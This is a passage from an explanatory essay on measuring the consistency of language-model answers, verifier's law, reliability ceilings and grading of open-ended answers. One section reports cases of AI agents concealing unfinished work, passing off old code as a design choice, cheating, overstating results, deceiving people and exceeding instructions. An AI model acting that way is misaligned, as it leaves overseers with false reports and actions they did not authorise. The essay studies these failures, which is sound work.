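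When models gave in on hard puzzles, it was mostly on ones they usually failed to solve. They adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about those puzzles, but in only 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually solved. When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, the rate of adopting wrong answers on the hard-to-check questions fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero for both.

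Models also gave stable answers to some questions that nobody can check. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from inventing exact figures or taking sides on policy. A stable answer to such a question may therefore reflect a rule the developers taught the model rather than evidence. The study had no category for explanations of why something happened.

### When do two explanations agree?

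In all of these tests, a grader could compare an answer with a number, a label or a known position. A program can easily confirm that two runs agree when both answer 84, but two explanations can agree in meaning without sharing a word. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a measure based on wording shows perfect consistency only if the wording is identical. Some of the instability people see in free text may therefore come from the measure.

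The usual remedy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, is to group the answers by meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that needs only the answers themselves:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, and a language model trained to recognise implication usually makes this judgement.
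3. Put answers with the same meaning in one group, and work out each group's share p of all the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p. It is zero if all the answers are in one group, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

Suppose five runs explain the café's bad March as follows:

- A: "Roadworks kept people off the street."
- B: "People avoided the street because of roadworks."
- C: "Roadworks and heavy rain kept people off the street."
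- D: "A rival café opened nearby and took customers."
- E: "Customers went to a new café that opened nearby."

C implies A, but A doesn't imply C, because A leaves out the rain. A strict rule therefore puts C in its own group. The table gives the entropy in bits and the number of agreeing pairs out of ten.

| How the answers are compared | Groups | Agreeing pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 2.32 |
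| Each implies the other | AB, C, DE | 2 | 1.52 |
| Same main cause | ABC, DE | 4 | 0.97 |
| Cause inside or outside the café | ABCDE | 10 | 0 |

The same five answers can look completely unstable or completely stable under different groupings. The right grouping depends on what the owner will do with the explanation. An owner deciding whether to ask the council for compensation needs to distinguish roadworks from a rival café, but may not care about the rain.

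Even with an agreed way to group answers, individual comparisons can be wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that its implication test matched human labels 92.7% of the time on one set of short questions and 95.5% on another. If each comparison is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one mistake among the ten pairs above. Long explanations are probably harder to compare. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which the test puts two correct answers in different groups because one adds a detail or presents the same facts in a different order.

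That paper instead converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also attaches the question to each answer before converting it, because the meaning of a short answer often depends on the question. Closeness is a looser test than mutual implication, but it may be risky for causal explanations. "The café cut its hours because sales fell" and "sales fell because the café cut its hours" share almost all their words but reverse cause and effect.

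Using too few runs causes an error in the other direction, because some meanings the model could produce never appear. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If n answers fall into k groups, and s of those groups contain only one answer, a simple estimate of the true number of meanings is kn/(n − s). For the strict grouping of the café answers, this gives 3 × 5/(5 − 1) = 3.75 meanings instead of three.

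McCabe and colleagues compared the uncorrected entropy from ten runs with an estimate from 100 runs. For all five models they tested, the gap was larger on biomedical questions, which can have up to 15 reference answers, than on HotpotQA questions, which have one. Using the same number of runs for every task can therefore make open-ended tasks look more stable than they are, while a strict test of whether answers mean the same thing makes them look less stable. Measured stability also depends on which part of an answer one compares. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that model judges' verdicts were more than 99% stable while their stated reasons varied.

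### Voting when no two answers are the same

Majority voting has the same problem. A program can count identical numerical answers and return the most common one, but each of the five café explanations would get one vote because no two are identical.

Alternatively, we can group the answers by meaning and choose one from the largest group. Under the strict rule, the roadworks and the rival café tie with two votes each. If C is grouped with A and B, the roadworks lead three to two, so the result depends on the grouping rule. We can also skip the groups and choose the answer that is closest on average to all the others, but this may favour a vague answer that overlaps a little with everything.

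A model can also read all the answers and write a consensus. This suits long texts, but the result depends on another model's judgement. It may also be an explanation that no run gave, though it could still be correct. For example, the consensus might be that the roadworks and the rival café each took some of the customers.

In Potatmitis and colleagues' tests, voting with the original prompts scored 0.23, compared with 0.28 for a single chain of thought, and its results varied about three times as much between runs. Better prompts and better extraction of the answers raised voting to 0.41 and the single chain to 0.40, so much of the initial problem was in how the software handled the answers. Two of the six tasks were also poorly suited to voting because they asked for a program or a sonnet, and runs seldom produce the same one twice.

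Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. McCabe and colleagues found that their estimate of the number of distinct meanings among a model's answers identified wrong answers at least as well as many more complicated methods. If a model gives five incompatible causes for one event, some must be wrong. But when a model repeats the same mistake across runs, as with the strawberry question, there is no disagreement to reveal it.

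### The same wrong genes every time

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) found repeated mistakes of this kind in a biology task. Three models received a table of statistics on 127 genes that might differ in activity between two types of tissue sample, and had to choose the 20 most likely to really differ. Riasat ran each model ten times and compared its choices with a ranking from standard statistical software. Agreement was the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

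| Model | Agreement between its own runs | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each model was perfectly stable across repeated runs, but GPT-5.2 chose only five of the 20 reference genes and Claude Opus 4.5 chose none. Stability alone would have been no reason to prefer Gemini.

But the scores don't all measure errors. The reference ranked genes only by statistical significance, while the prompt included an instruction to consider the size of the difference too. GPT-5.2 may have given more weight to size. Claude's result is harder to justify, because in a related test it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. It also gave the same answer when Riasat changed the ranking criterion. Claude may never have properly received the table, but even then, the fault wouldn't have shown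 in its ten identical lists.

Riasat ran all the models at temperature 0 on a single dataset, so the perfect stability may not carry over to ordinary use. Riasat also describes the two prompts as equivalent in meaning, but one asks the model to weigh size and significance together, and the other tells it to rank mainly by size. Gemini kept only three of its 20 genes when the prompt changed. Riasat counts this as sensitivity to wording, but changing the list was reasonable because the ranking criterion had changed.

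*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch between stability and accuracy when models answered questions about cities from a supplied briefing. Over ten runs, the small model Gemma-3-1B was moderately stable, but only 40% of its output was true to the briefing, one of the two lowest shares in the study. Stability is therefore evidence of truth only when there is an independent reason to think the model is usually right.

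### What a fair comparison would need

If a study found that models change their causal explanations more often than their answers to geometry problems, several differences other than the kind of reasoning could explain the result.

A task's difficulty affects how stable a model's answers look. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. Very hard questions look stable too. In Potatmitis and colleagues' temperature tests, one strategy met the rules for every sonnet and another never did, so neither score varied. A fair study would compare kinds of task using questions that the model gets right equally often.

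A model may repeat a well-known answer from its training data without working it out. Thomas notes that models may have memorised facts about famous systems. Writing new questions for every kind of task would reduce this problem, as would using invented names and numbers.

A long explanation has more places where two runs can diverge. If an explanation makes ten claims and each independently has a 95% chance of reappearing in the next run, all ten will reappear only about 60% of the time. To control for length, researchers could set the same limit for every task or compare only the main conclusion.

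The server failures that engineers caused on purpose would suit such a study. A researcher could ask a model to name the faulty service in one set of runs and to give an open-ended explanation of the same failure in another. The case would be about equally familiar in both sets, and its cause about equally hard to find, so a difference in stability would mostly come from the form of the answer.

The researcher would also have to test the measure itself. People could word one explanation in ten ways without changing its meaning, and the researcher could run all ten through the grouping method. The entropy of the resulting groups should be zero, and anything above that is an error in the measure.

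## Why do models do better on tasks that can be checked?

Language models are strongest at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. One explanation is that developers can use a checker to train a model on a great many geometry problems, but have no checker for questions like the one about the café's bad March. Another is that a geometry problem usually contains everything needed to work out the answer, while the café owner's question doesn't. Better ways of rewarding answers should close the gap if training is the main cause, but no amount of training will close it if the question itself leaves the answer open.

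### How a checker's verdict trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Suppose the problem is to find the area of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. One common version of the method works like this:

1. The model writes several different answers to the problem, say eight.
2. A program compares each final number with 84. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose three answers match.
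3. The training software subtracts the average reward, 3/8 or 0.375, from each reward. The three right answers now score +0.625 and the five wrong ones −0.375.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its token probabilities. Text like the right answers becomes more probable, and text like the wrong ones less so.
5. The software repeats this with other problems.

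In symbols, step 4 moves the parameters in the direction that increases Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log P(yᵢ), where rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and P(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes that answer. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A checker therefore helps most with problems that the model solves some of the time.

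Training doesn't require worked solutions, but it rewards the whole text when the final number is right. One of the three right answers might have used the false rule that a triangle's area is twice its perimeter. Training would then make the model more likely to use it, unless the problems included triangles for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

In *Verifiability*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy lists three requirements for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start a new attempt, it must be able to make many, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one. The café owner's question meets the first two, since a model can write any number of explanations, but no program can determine which deserve a reward. Karpathy expects models to improve on tasks like this only through weaker methods, such as imitating human examples, or because skills learned on other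 tasks happen to carry over.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and makes the bolder prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He names five conditions that make a task suitable for training.

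| Condition | Area of a triangle | Why the café lost customers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Met | Partly met: people may disagree about which of several causes to name |
| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | Met | Not met: asking former customers would take weeks |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Met | Not met: every café needs its own investigation |
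| Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the answer | Met for the number, less so for the reasoning | Not met: a grader has to rely on how plausible the answer sounds |
| Continuous reward: answers to one problem can be ranked | Not met, but the share of right answers over many attempts gives a scale | Partly met: graders can rank explanations, but unreliably |

People can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of tests for a program. The engineers who introduced faults into an online shop did the same for a causal question by recording each fault, so that a program could then check thousands of diagnoses in seconds. How well a task meets the five conditions therefore depends on how it is set up as well as on its subject.

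As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weak evidence because, as he also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. If nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, nearly all solved benchmarks will be too, whether or not checking helps with training. He also calls the relationship "proportional" without proposing a scale for how verifiable a task is.

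*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about why AI agents are much stronger on some tasks than on others. It used records of agents attempting tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found little or no support for any of the hypotheses. Its author attributes this mostly to the method and the dataset, but also came to doubt that simple, measurable properties of tasks can describe the pattern.

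### Is checking always easier than solving?

A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but little time to check. Wei gives other examples where checking is as hard as solving, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The class called NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. Under this definition, the checker receives the proof along with the answer.

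Checking an answer without a proof can be harder than producing it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Similarly, writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

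These examples show that checking isn't always easier than solving, but they matter less if the person who set the task can reject answers that are hard to check. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and someone who asks for a product of two primes can ask for the primes as well. The checker then only has to check answers that come with a usable proof.

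That solution works less well when the claim is that something is absent. If someone points out a security hole in a program, others can usually confirm it easily. Confirming that the program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack, which is even harder if the program's author has tried to hide a hole.

A causal explanation usually includes a claim of this kind. The café owner can confirm that the road was closed in March, but showing that sales wouldn't have fallen anyway requires ruling out every other cause, including any that nobody has thought of. The owner could ask for a proof, but no model could supply one.

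### How much of the answer the question determines

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes a limit that applies no matter how well a model has been trained. The paper uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty also used in tests of whether answers agree. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options.

Let X be the prompt and Y the answer that the model should give. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

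R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

The model computes its reply from the prompt, with some randomness unrelated to the right answer. The data processing inequality, a standard result, implies that the reply can't contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's size or design. This ceiling already assumes an ideal model that captures exactly how prompts and answers are related, so real models fall below it.

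The remaining gap, 1 − R*, has two parts. The resolvable gap comes from information that someone could supply, such as a document or a test result. The subjective gap comes from matters with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste.

Suppose the café's trouble has four equally likely possible causes, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty: roadworks, a rival café, a broken coffee machine or a price rise. The owner's prompt makes clear that the cause came from outside the café, which removes 1 bit and leaves the roadworks and the rival. In half of such cases, the owner could use daily sales figures to tell which of the two was responsible. In the other half, both did equal damage, and which one counts as "the" cause depends on who is asking.

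| Part of the uncertainty | Bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt settles it | 1 | 50%, the ceiling R* |
| More data would settle it | 0.5 | 25%, the resolvable gap |
| It has no fixed value | 0.5 | 25%, the subjective gap |

Adding the sales figures to the prompt would raise the ceiling from 50% to 75%, and no other information could raise it further. Majumdar uses this to explain why it helps to let a model search documents or use a calculator, since both put missing information into the prompt.

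The reliability ceiling, R*, measures how much the prompt helps. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the share of right answers, because a model can do well without that help when one answer is very common. Suppose nine in ten patients with a certain cough have a cold, the rest have flu, and the prompt doesn't help to tell them apart. The ceiling is zero, but a model that always answers "a cold" will be right 90% of the time.

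Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes by their gap. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a gap that more information could close, while creative writing and open-ended advice always keep a subjective gap. The café owner's question about March doesn't fit this scheme well. Because of the causal hierarchy, even unlimited data can leave open what would have happened without the roadworks. Yet the answer need not depend on anyone's taste, and it may have a definite value that nobody can find out.

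### Many good answers to one question

Entropy also rises when a task has many good answers. Suppose a task has eight equally likely correct programs. Knowing the task then leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the program's text, so the ceiling is below 1 even though all eight programs are correct. Prose proofs have the same problem, because two correct proofs rarely use the same words.

Majumdar replies that outputs should count as the same answer if they do the same job. If all eight programs pass the same tests, they count as one answer, so the 3 bits disappear and the ceiling is 1 again. The equivalent for prose is to group texts by meaning.

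This reply works for programs because the tests decide which outputs are equivalent, but there is no such test for the café. The entropy of five explanations for the bad March ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits, depending on which ones counted as the same. The ceiling has no definite value until someone chooses a rule for grouping the answers, and a rule that reliably groups the acceptable ones together already does most of what a verifier does. The formula therefore describes the difference between tasks better than it explains why some can be checked.

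Majumdar looks for signs of a ceiling in published test scores, using an index that is high when the five best models have nearly the same score. Mathematics tests with a high index all have near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests also have a high index, but their top scores are well below the maximum, as if the models had reached a ceiling there. However, the five models could also get similar scores because their developers trained them in similar ways. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

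Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. If every token has at least a probability ε of ruining the answer, the chance that an answer of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, that is about 37%. A checker that catches and repairs errors along the way can slow this decline. This works well for code, where many mistakes, such as a missing bracket, are visible close to where they occur, but badly for a poem, because whether a line succeeds can depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

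Checkable tasks can therefore have an advantage even without extra training. On the arithmetic puzzle, for example, exact checks on partial solutions improved the scores. But the bound of 37% assumes that later text can't undo an earlier error. A reasoning model can correct a mistake in its chain of thought by starting again, so it may do better than 37%.

### Training on how good an answer looks

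Developers can also use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check, by having people or models grade the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that such grading has taught models to make their work look successful.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a task has ten parts and the model has completed eight. If it reports that two are missing, the grader gives it 8 points. If it doesn't report this, it gets 10 points when the grader doesn't notice and 4 when the grader does. With a grader who notices 20% of the time, not reporting scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points on average, so training will favour it. Reporting the missing parts scores higher only if the grader notices more than a third of the time, and a program that tests all ten parts always detects that two are missing.

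Greenblatt reports that he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model added new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model presented the old code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

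He reports that on other large or hard-to-check tasks, the models similarly skipped difficult parts, played down problems and sometimes cheated. On some kinds of very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, he saw Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but a confident write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer too.

All this is Greenblatt's personal experience, mostly with two models Anthropic has since replaced. He points out that he uses models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. His explanation is a guess. He didn't compare models trained with different graders, and he accepts that some of the failures may come from a lack of skill.

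METR has wider evidence of this behaviour, though not of its cause. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on METR's own tests and incident reports from the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. When progress was easy to verify, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

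### Is progress slower on hard-to-check tasks?

Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people often confuse being weaker at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and he gives two reasons to expect it to catch up. First, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. Second, skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to the rest.

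Some of Todd's evidence comes from tests. On Harvey LAB, a test of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. In another test he cites, models and experts score philosophical arguments. He expects the models to match the experts in 2028 if the trend continues.

Other evidence concerns what people like or buy. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Todd also reports that books with substantial AI-generated text account for about 10% of book revenue. These figures are relevant to fiction, which aims largely to please readers, but they are poor evidence about explanations because a false explanation can also please readers, which is Greenblatt's concern.

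Personal impressions are the weakest evidence. Todd quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026 and was deeply impressed by it four months later. Griffin's change of mind may reflect real progress, but it doesn't measure that progress.

Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Research taste means skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Several groups have tried to measure it or related abilities.

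### Tests of open-ended research

In TasteVal, a test that Todd cites, models design experiments that show how to improve some result, such as a model's performance on a specific task after further training. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computation.

Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

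In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

Two further tests used tasks from the evaluators' own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. One of METR's new tasks was to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

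| Test | What decided the grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, cited by Todd | Performance reached for the computing used | Models have improved faster since about the start of 2026 |
| Owen and Bye | Gain in performance | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors' judgement | The authors rejected both papers |
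| Hong | Epoch AI's standard for employees | None of the six models met it |
| Kinniment and colleagues | METR staff's judgement | Staff found none of the designs useful |

The top two rows are the most informative about verifier's law because both tests had a numerical score. TasteVal measures how well models choose experiments, a seemingly subjective skill, by the results of their choices. Models' progress on this measure sped up around the start of 2026, which supports Todd's claim that judgement can improve quickly. This progress is less useful as evidence about tasks that nobody can check, because TasteVal made good judgement checkable.

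Owen and Bye's result shows that a score isn't enough for models to do well. The models could measure how well each idea worked, but they found nothing close to the human method. One reason may be that every check required a long experiment, so the task failed Wei's condition that a check should take seconds. Another may be that inventing a method is harder than choosing between experiments. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Measurements also showed that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which supports one of Greenblatt's complaints.

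The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This matches the pattern Karpathy and Greenblatt describe. However, the study covers only two papers, and the graders had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach.

Agents that choose their own research questions have similar weaknesses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that produced five papers this way. AI reviewers rated them as favourable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low in novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' ratings with human decisions, so the ratings are weak evidence of the papers' quality.

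A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide progress. Suppose a research paper has to meet ten independent requirements to be useful. A model with an 80% chance of meeting each one will produce a useful paper only about 11% of the time, while a model with a 95% chance will succeed about 60% of the time. Two generations of models could both fail in a study of two papers even if the later one were much better. The bottom three rows of the table therefore show how good models are now, but not how fast they are improving.

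### Can the ceiling explain these failures?

Comparing models with people helps to separate the two explanations. Majumdar's ceiling depends only on the information available, so it would apply equally to a person with the same information. If people given the same information do better than models, the difference must come from something else, such as training or general ability.

The original researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study answered their research questions, so the failure wasn't due to unanswerable questions, although the researchers may have had far more than six days. In another of METR's new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, Newsroom America reports. This also suggests that models could still do better, but the comparison may favour people if scores were judged against what other people had said.

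Hong's result is harder to interpret because Epoch AI's employees know things that a prompt may leave out, such as what a colleague did last month and what the reader of a report wants. This missing information, which Majumdar would call a resolvable gap, could explain part of the models' failure. If so, giving the models more background would help, perhaps more than further training.

None of these tests varied only the quality of the reward during training, so they can't show how much of the gap training explains. They do make it unlikely that the ceiling explains most of the failures in open-ended research. The café owner's question is different, because the sales figures don't contain enough information for even an experienced accountant to confirm the cause. A better-trained model might suggest more of the possible causes and describe the uncertainty more accurately, but it couldn't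 confirm the cause from those figures either.

Greenblatt and Todd disagree less than their titles suggest. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will be much reduced within a year. But he thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Todd expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many difficult-to-verify tasks. Testing that forecast will require a way to grade those tasks without mistaking persuasive wrong answers for correct ones.

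## How are unconstrained answers graded, and how far can the grades be trusted?

Suppose the café owner asks again why a third of the customers disappeared in March, and a model replies: "Roadworks closed the pavement outside, so fewer people walked past. A rival café opened nearby that month, but it serves mostly students, so it took none of your customers. Without the roadworks, sales would have matched February's." Suppose the roadworks were the cause, but the model made up the detail about students. An ideal grader would accept the cause and object to the detail. The usual grading methods differ in which of these they can do.

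### Comparing the reply with a reference answer

A reference answer is one that someone has accepted as correct in advance. For example, the owner's accountant might have written, "Roadworks reduced the number of passers-by." Comparing the wording is as unreliable here as between runs, because a correct explanation can share few words with the reference and a wrong one can share most of them. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) call such comparisons weak for this reason in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, a study of explanations for software failures.

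A model judge can compare meanings instead. It would accept the reply because the causes match, but it would have no basis for marking down what the reply says about the students, because the reference answer doesn't mention them. If the accountant was wrong and the rival café was the real cause, the judge would reject every correct explanation.

A more detailed reference can also cover the reasoning. For *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 3,062 questions about images and short videos, such as where a liquid will flow. For each question, trained annotators drew a diagram of the objects, properties and events involved, with arrows from causes to effects. A model judge then checked whether a tested model's explanation included each element of the diagram.

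Tang and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On 320 examples, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.82 with a human annotator and 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures are high, but the judge only had to find listed items in a text, which is much easier than judging an explanation without a list. GPT-4o produced the study's main scores, so the figures for GPT-5.4 don't directly apply to those scores. The method also penalises short explanations. One model that Tang and colleagues trained answered 71% of the questions correctly, but its explanations covered only 26% of the causal arrows. That low coverage may reflect short explanations as well as wrong ones.

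### Turning the question into multiple choice

If the owner offered the model four causes to choose from, the model would not have to say anything about students, so the invented detail would never come up. Someone would still have to know which cause was right.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, avoided the need for a known answer. They took about 20,000 requests from datasets that recorded which of two replies was preferred, showed a model both replies in random order, and rewarded it for picking the preferred one. Two reasoning models trained this way averaged 2.6 and 3.29 points higher across seven tests of open-ended work than the same models trained on scores from a separate grading model.

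The answer key in this method records a preference, which may favour a persuasive explanation over a true one. Choosing the better of two explanations is also a different skill from writing one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on the multiple-choice questions, its replies became much shorter than with ordinary training, so they mixed in a small amount of ordinary training.

### Scoring the reply with a checklist

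A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, and a checklist is a rubric made up of yes-or-no questions. The owner might use these four:

- Does the reply name something that happened in March?
- Does it explain how that could have reduced sales?
- Does it say what would have happened otherwise?
- Does it give evidence against other causes?

The reply passes every question except the last, because it gives no evidence that the rival serves students. It scores 3 out of 4, and the owner can see which claim needs support. But a reply that blamed a bus strike could get the same score even if the strike kept nobody away. The checklist has no question about whether the reply names the right cause, because nobody could grade that question.

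*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when a checklist grades answers more accurately than a single pass-or-fail verdict. Averaging over K checklist items reduces random error. If the judge's mistakes on different items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. But averaging also gives partial credit to answers that should fail.

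To compare the two effects, they count an answer as correct only if it meets every item. For an incorrect answer, the checklist's expected squared error is no larger than that of the single verdict if

(f + (s − f)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F.

Here Δ is the share of items the answer really meets, s is the chance that the judge ticks an item that is met, and f the chance that it ticks one that isn't. F is the chance that a judge giving a single verdict would pass the answer. With four items, s = 95% and f = 10%, the left side takes these values:

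| Items the incorrect answer meets | Left side | The checklist is sure to be at least as good if a single verdict would pass such answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.16 | at least 16% of the time |
| 2 of 4 | 0.34 | at least 34% of the time |
| 3 of 4 | 0.61 | at least 61% of the time |

A checklist is therefore most useful for catching answers that fail on most counts, and least useful for catching an answer that is good except for one serious fault, such as a persuasive but false explanation.

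In Dash and colleagues' experiments, training on checklist grades improved a model's ability to follow instructions, as measured by a program, by up to 11.1 points. But when a model graded its own work without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its measured ability fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

### Asking a model or an expert for a verdict

A model judge can also grade the reply without a reference answer or a checklist. This takes little effort and works for any text. The judge might flag the claim about students as unsupported, or it might treat the extra detail as a sign of thoroughness.

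An expert can contribute facts that aren't in the text. For example, someone who runs another café on the same street may know that the rival's customers are mostly office workers, and would object to the claim. But experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Even they can only judge how plausible the reply is about the main cause.

### Checks that can only show an answer wrong

Suppose the owner's records show that sales fell on 1 March, but the pavement didn't close until the 20th. The roadworks can't explain the lower sales before then, so the reply is at least partly wrong. If both happened on 1 March, the reply passes this check, but so would any explanation naming something else that began that day.

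Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much such one-sided checks reveal. These are their results for a small open model, Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Passed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (TACO) | A few example tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
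| Programming (CodeContests) | A few example tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Logic puzzles | Some of the puzzle's constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Competition mathematics | The model looks for errors in its own answer | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Rejections were almost always correct, but passes were much less reliable in some cases than in others. The example tests caught about nine in ten wrong programs in both programming sets, yet most of the programs that passed were wrong in TACO and right in CodeContests. The results differ because the model wrote correct programs less often for TACO, about 6% of the time compared with about 25% for CodeContests, judging from these figures. Out of 1,000 TACO programs, roughly 60 were right and 940 wrong. If 12% of the wrong ones passed, that would be about 113 programs, almost twice the number of right ones.

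The café explanation is most like the mathematics task, because no program can test it and a model would have to look for errors. When Qwen3-4B checked its own answers this way, it missed seven out of eight of the wrong ones. A stronger model, or one checking another model's work, might do better.

### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two models and passes 95% of the correct answers. Model A is right 70% of the time, and 30% of its wrong answers pass. Model B is right 60% of the time, but it writes more persuasively, and 60% of its wrong answers pass.

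| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 600 |
| Right answers that pass | 665 | 570 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 400 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 90 | 240 |
| Score | 75.5% | 81% |

Model B is ten points worse but scores 5.5 points higher. Grading a million answers would only make these misleading scores more precise.

If a is the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, the score is m = sa + f(1 − a). Dash and colleagues use an equivalent formula for a judge that gives a single verdict. Solving it for a gives

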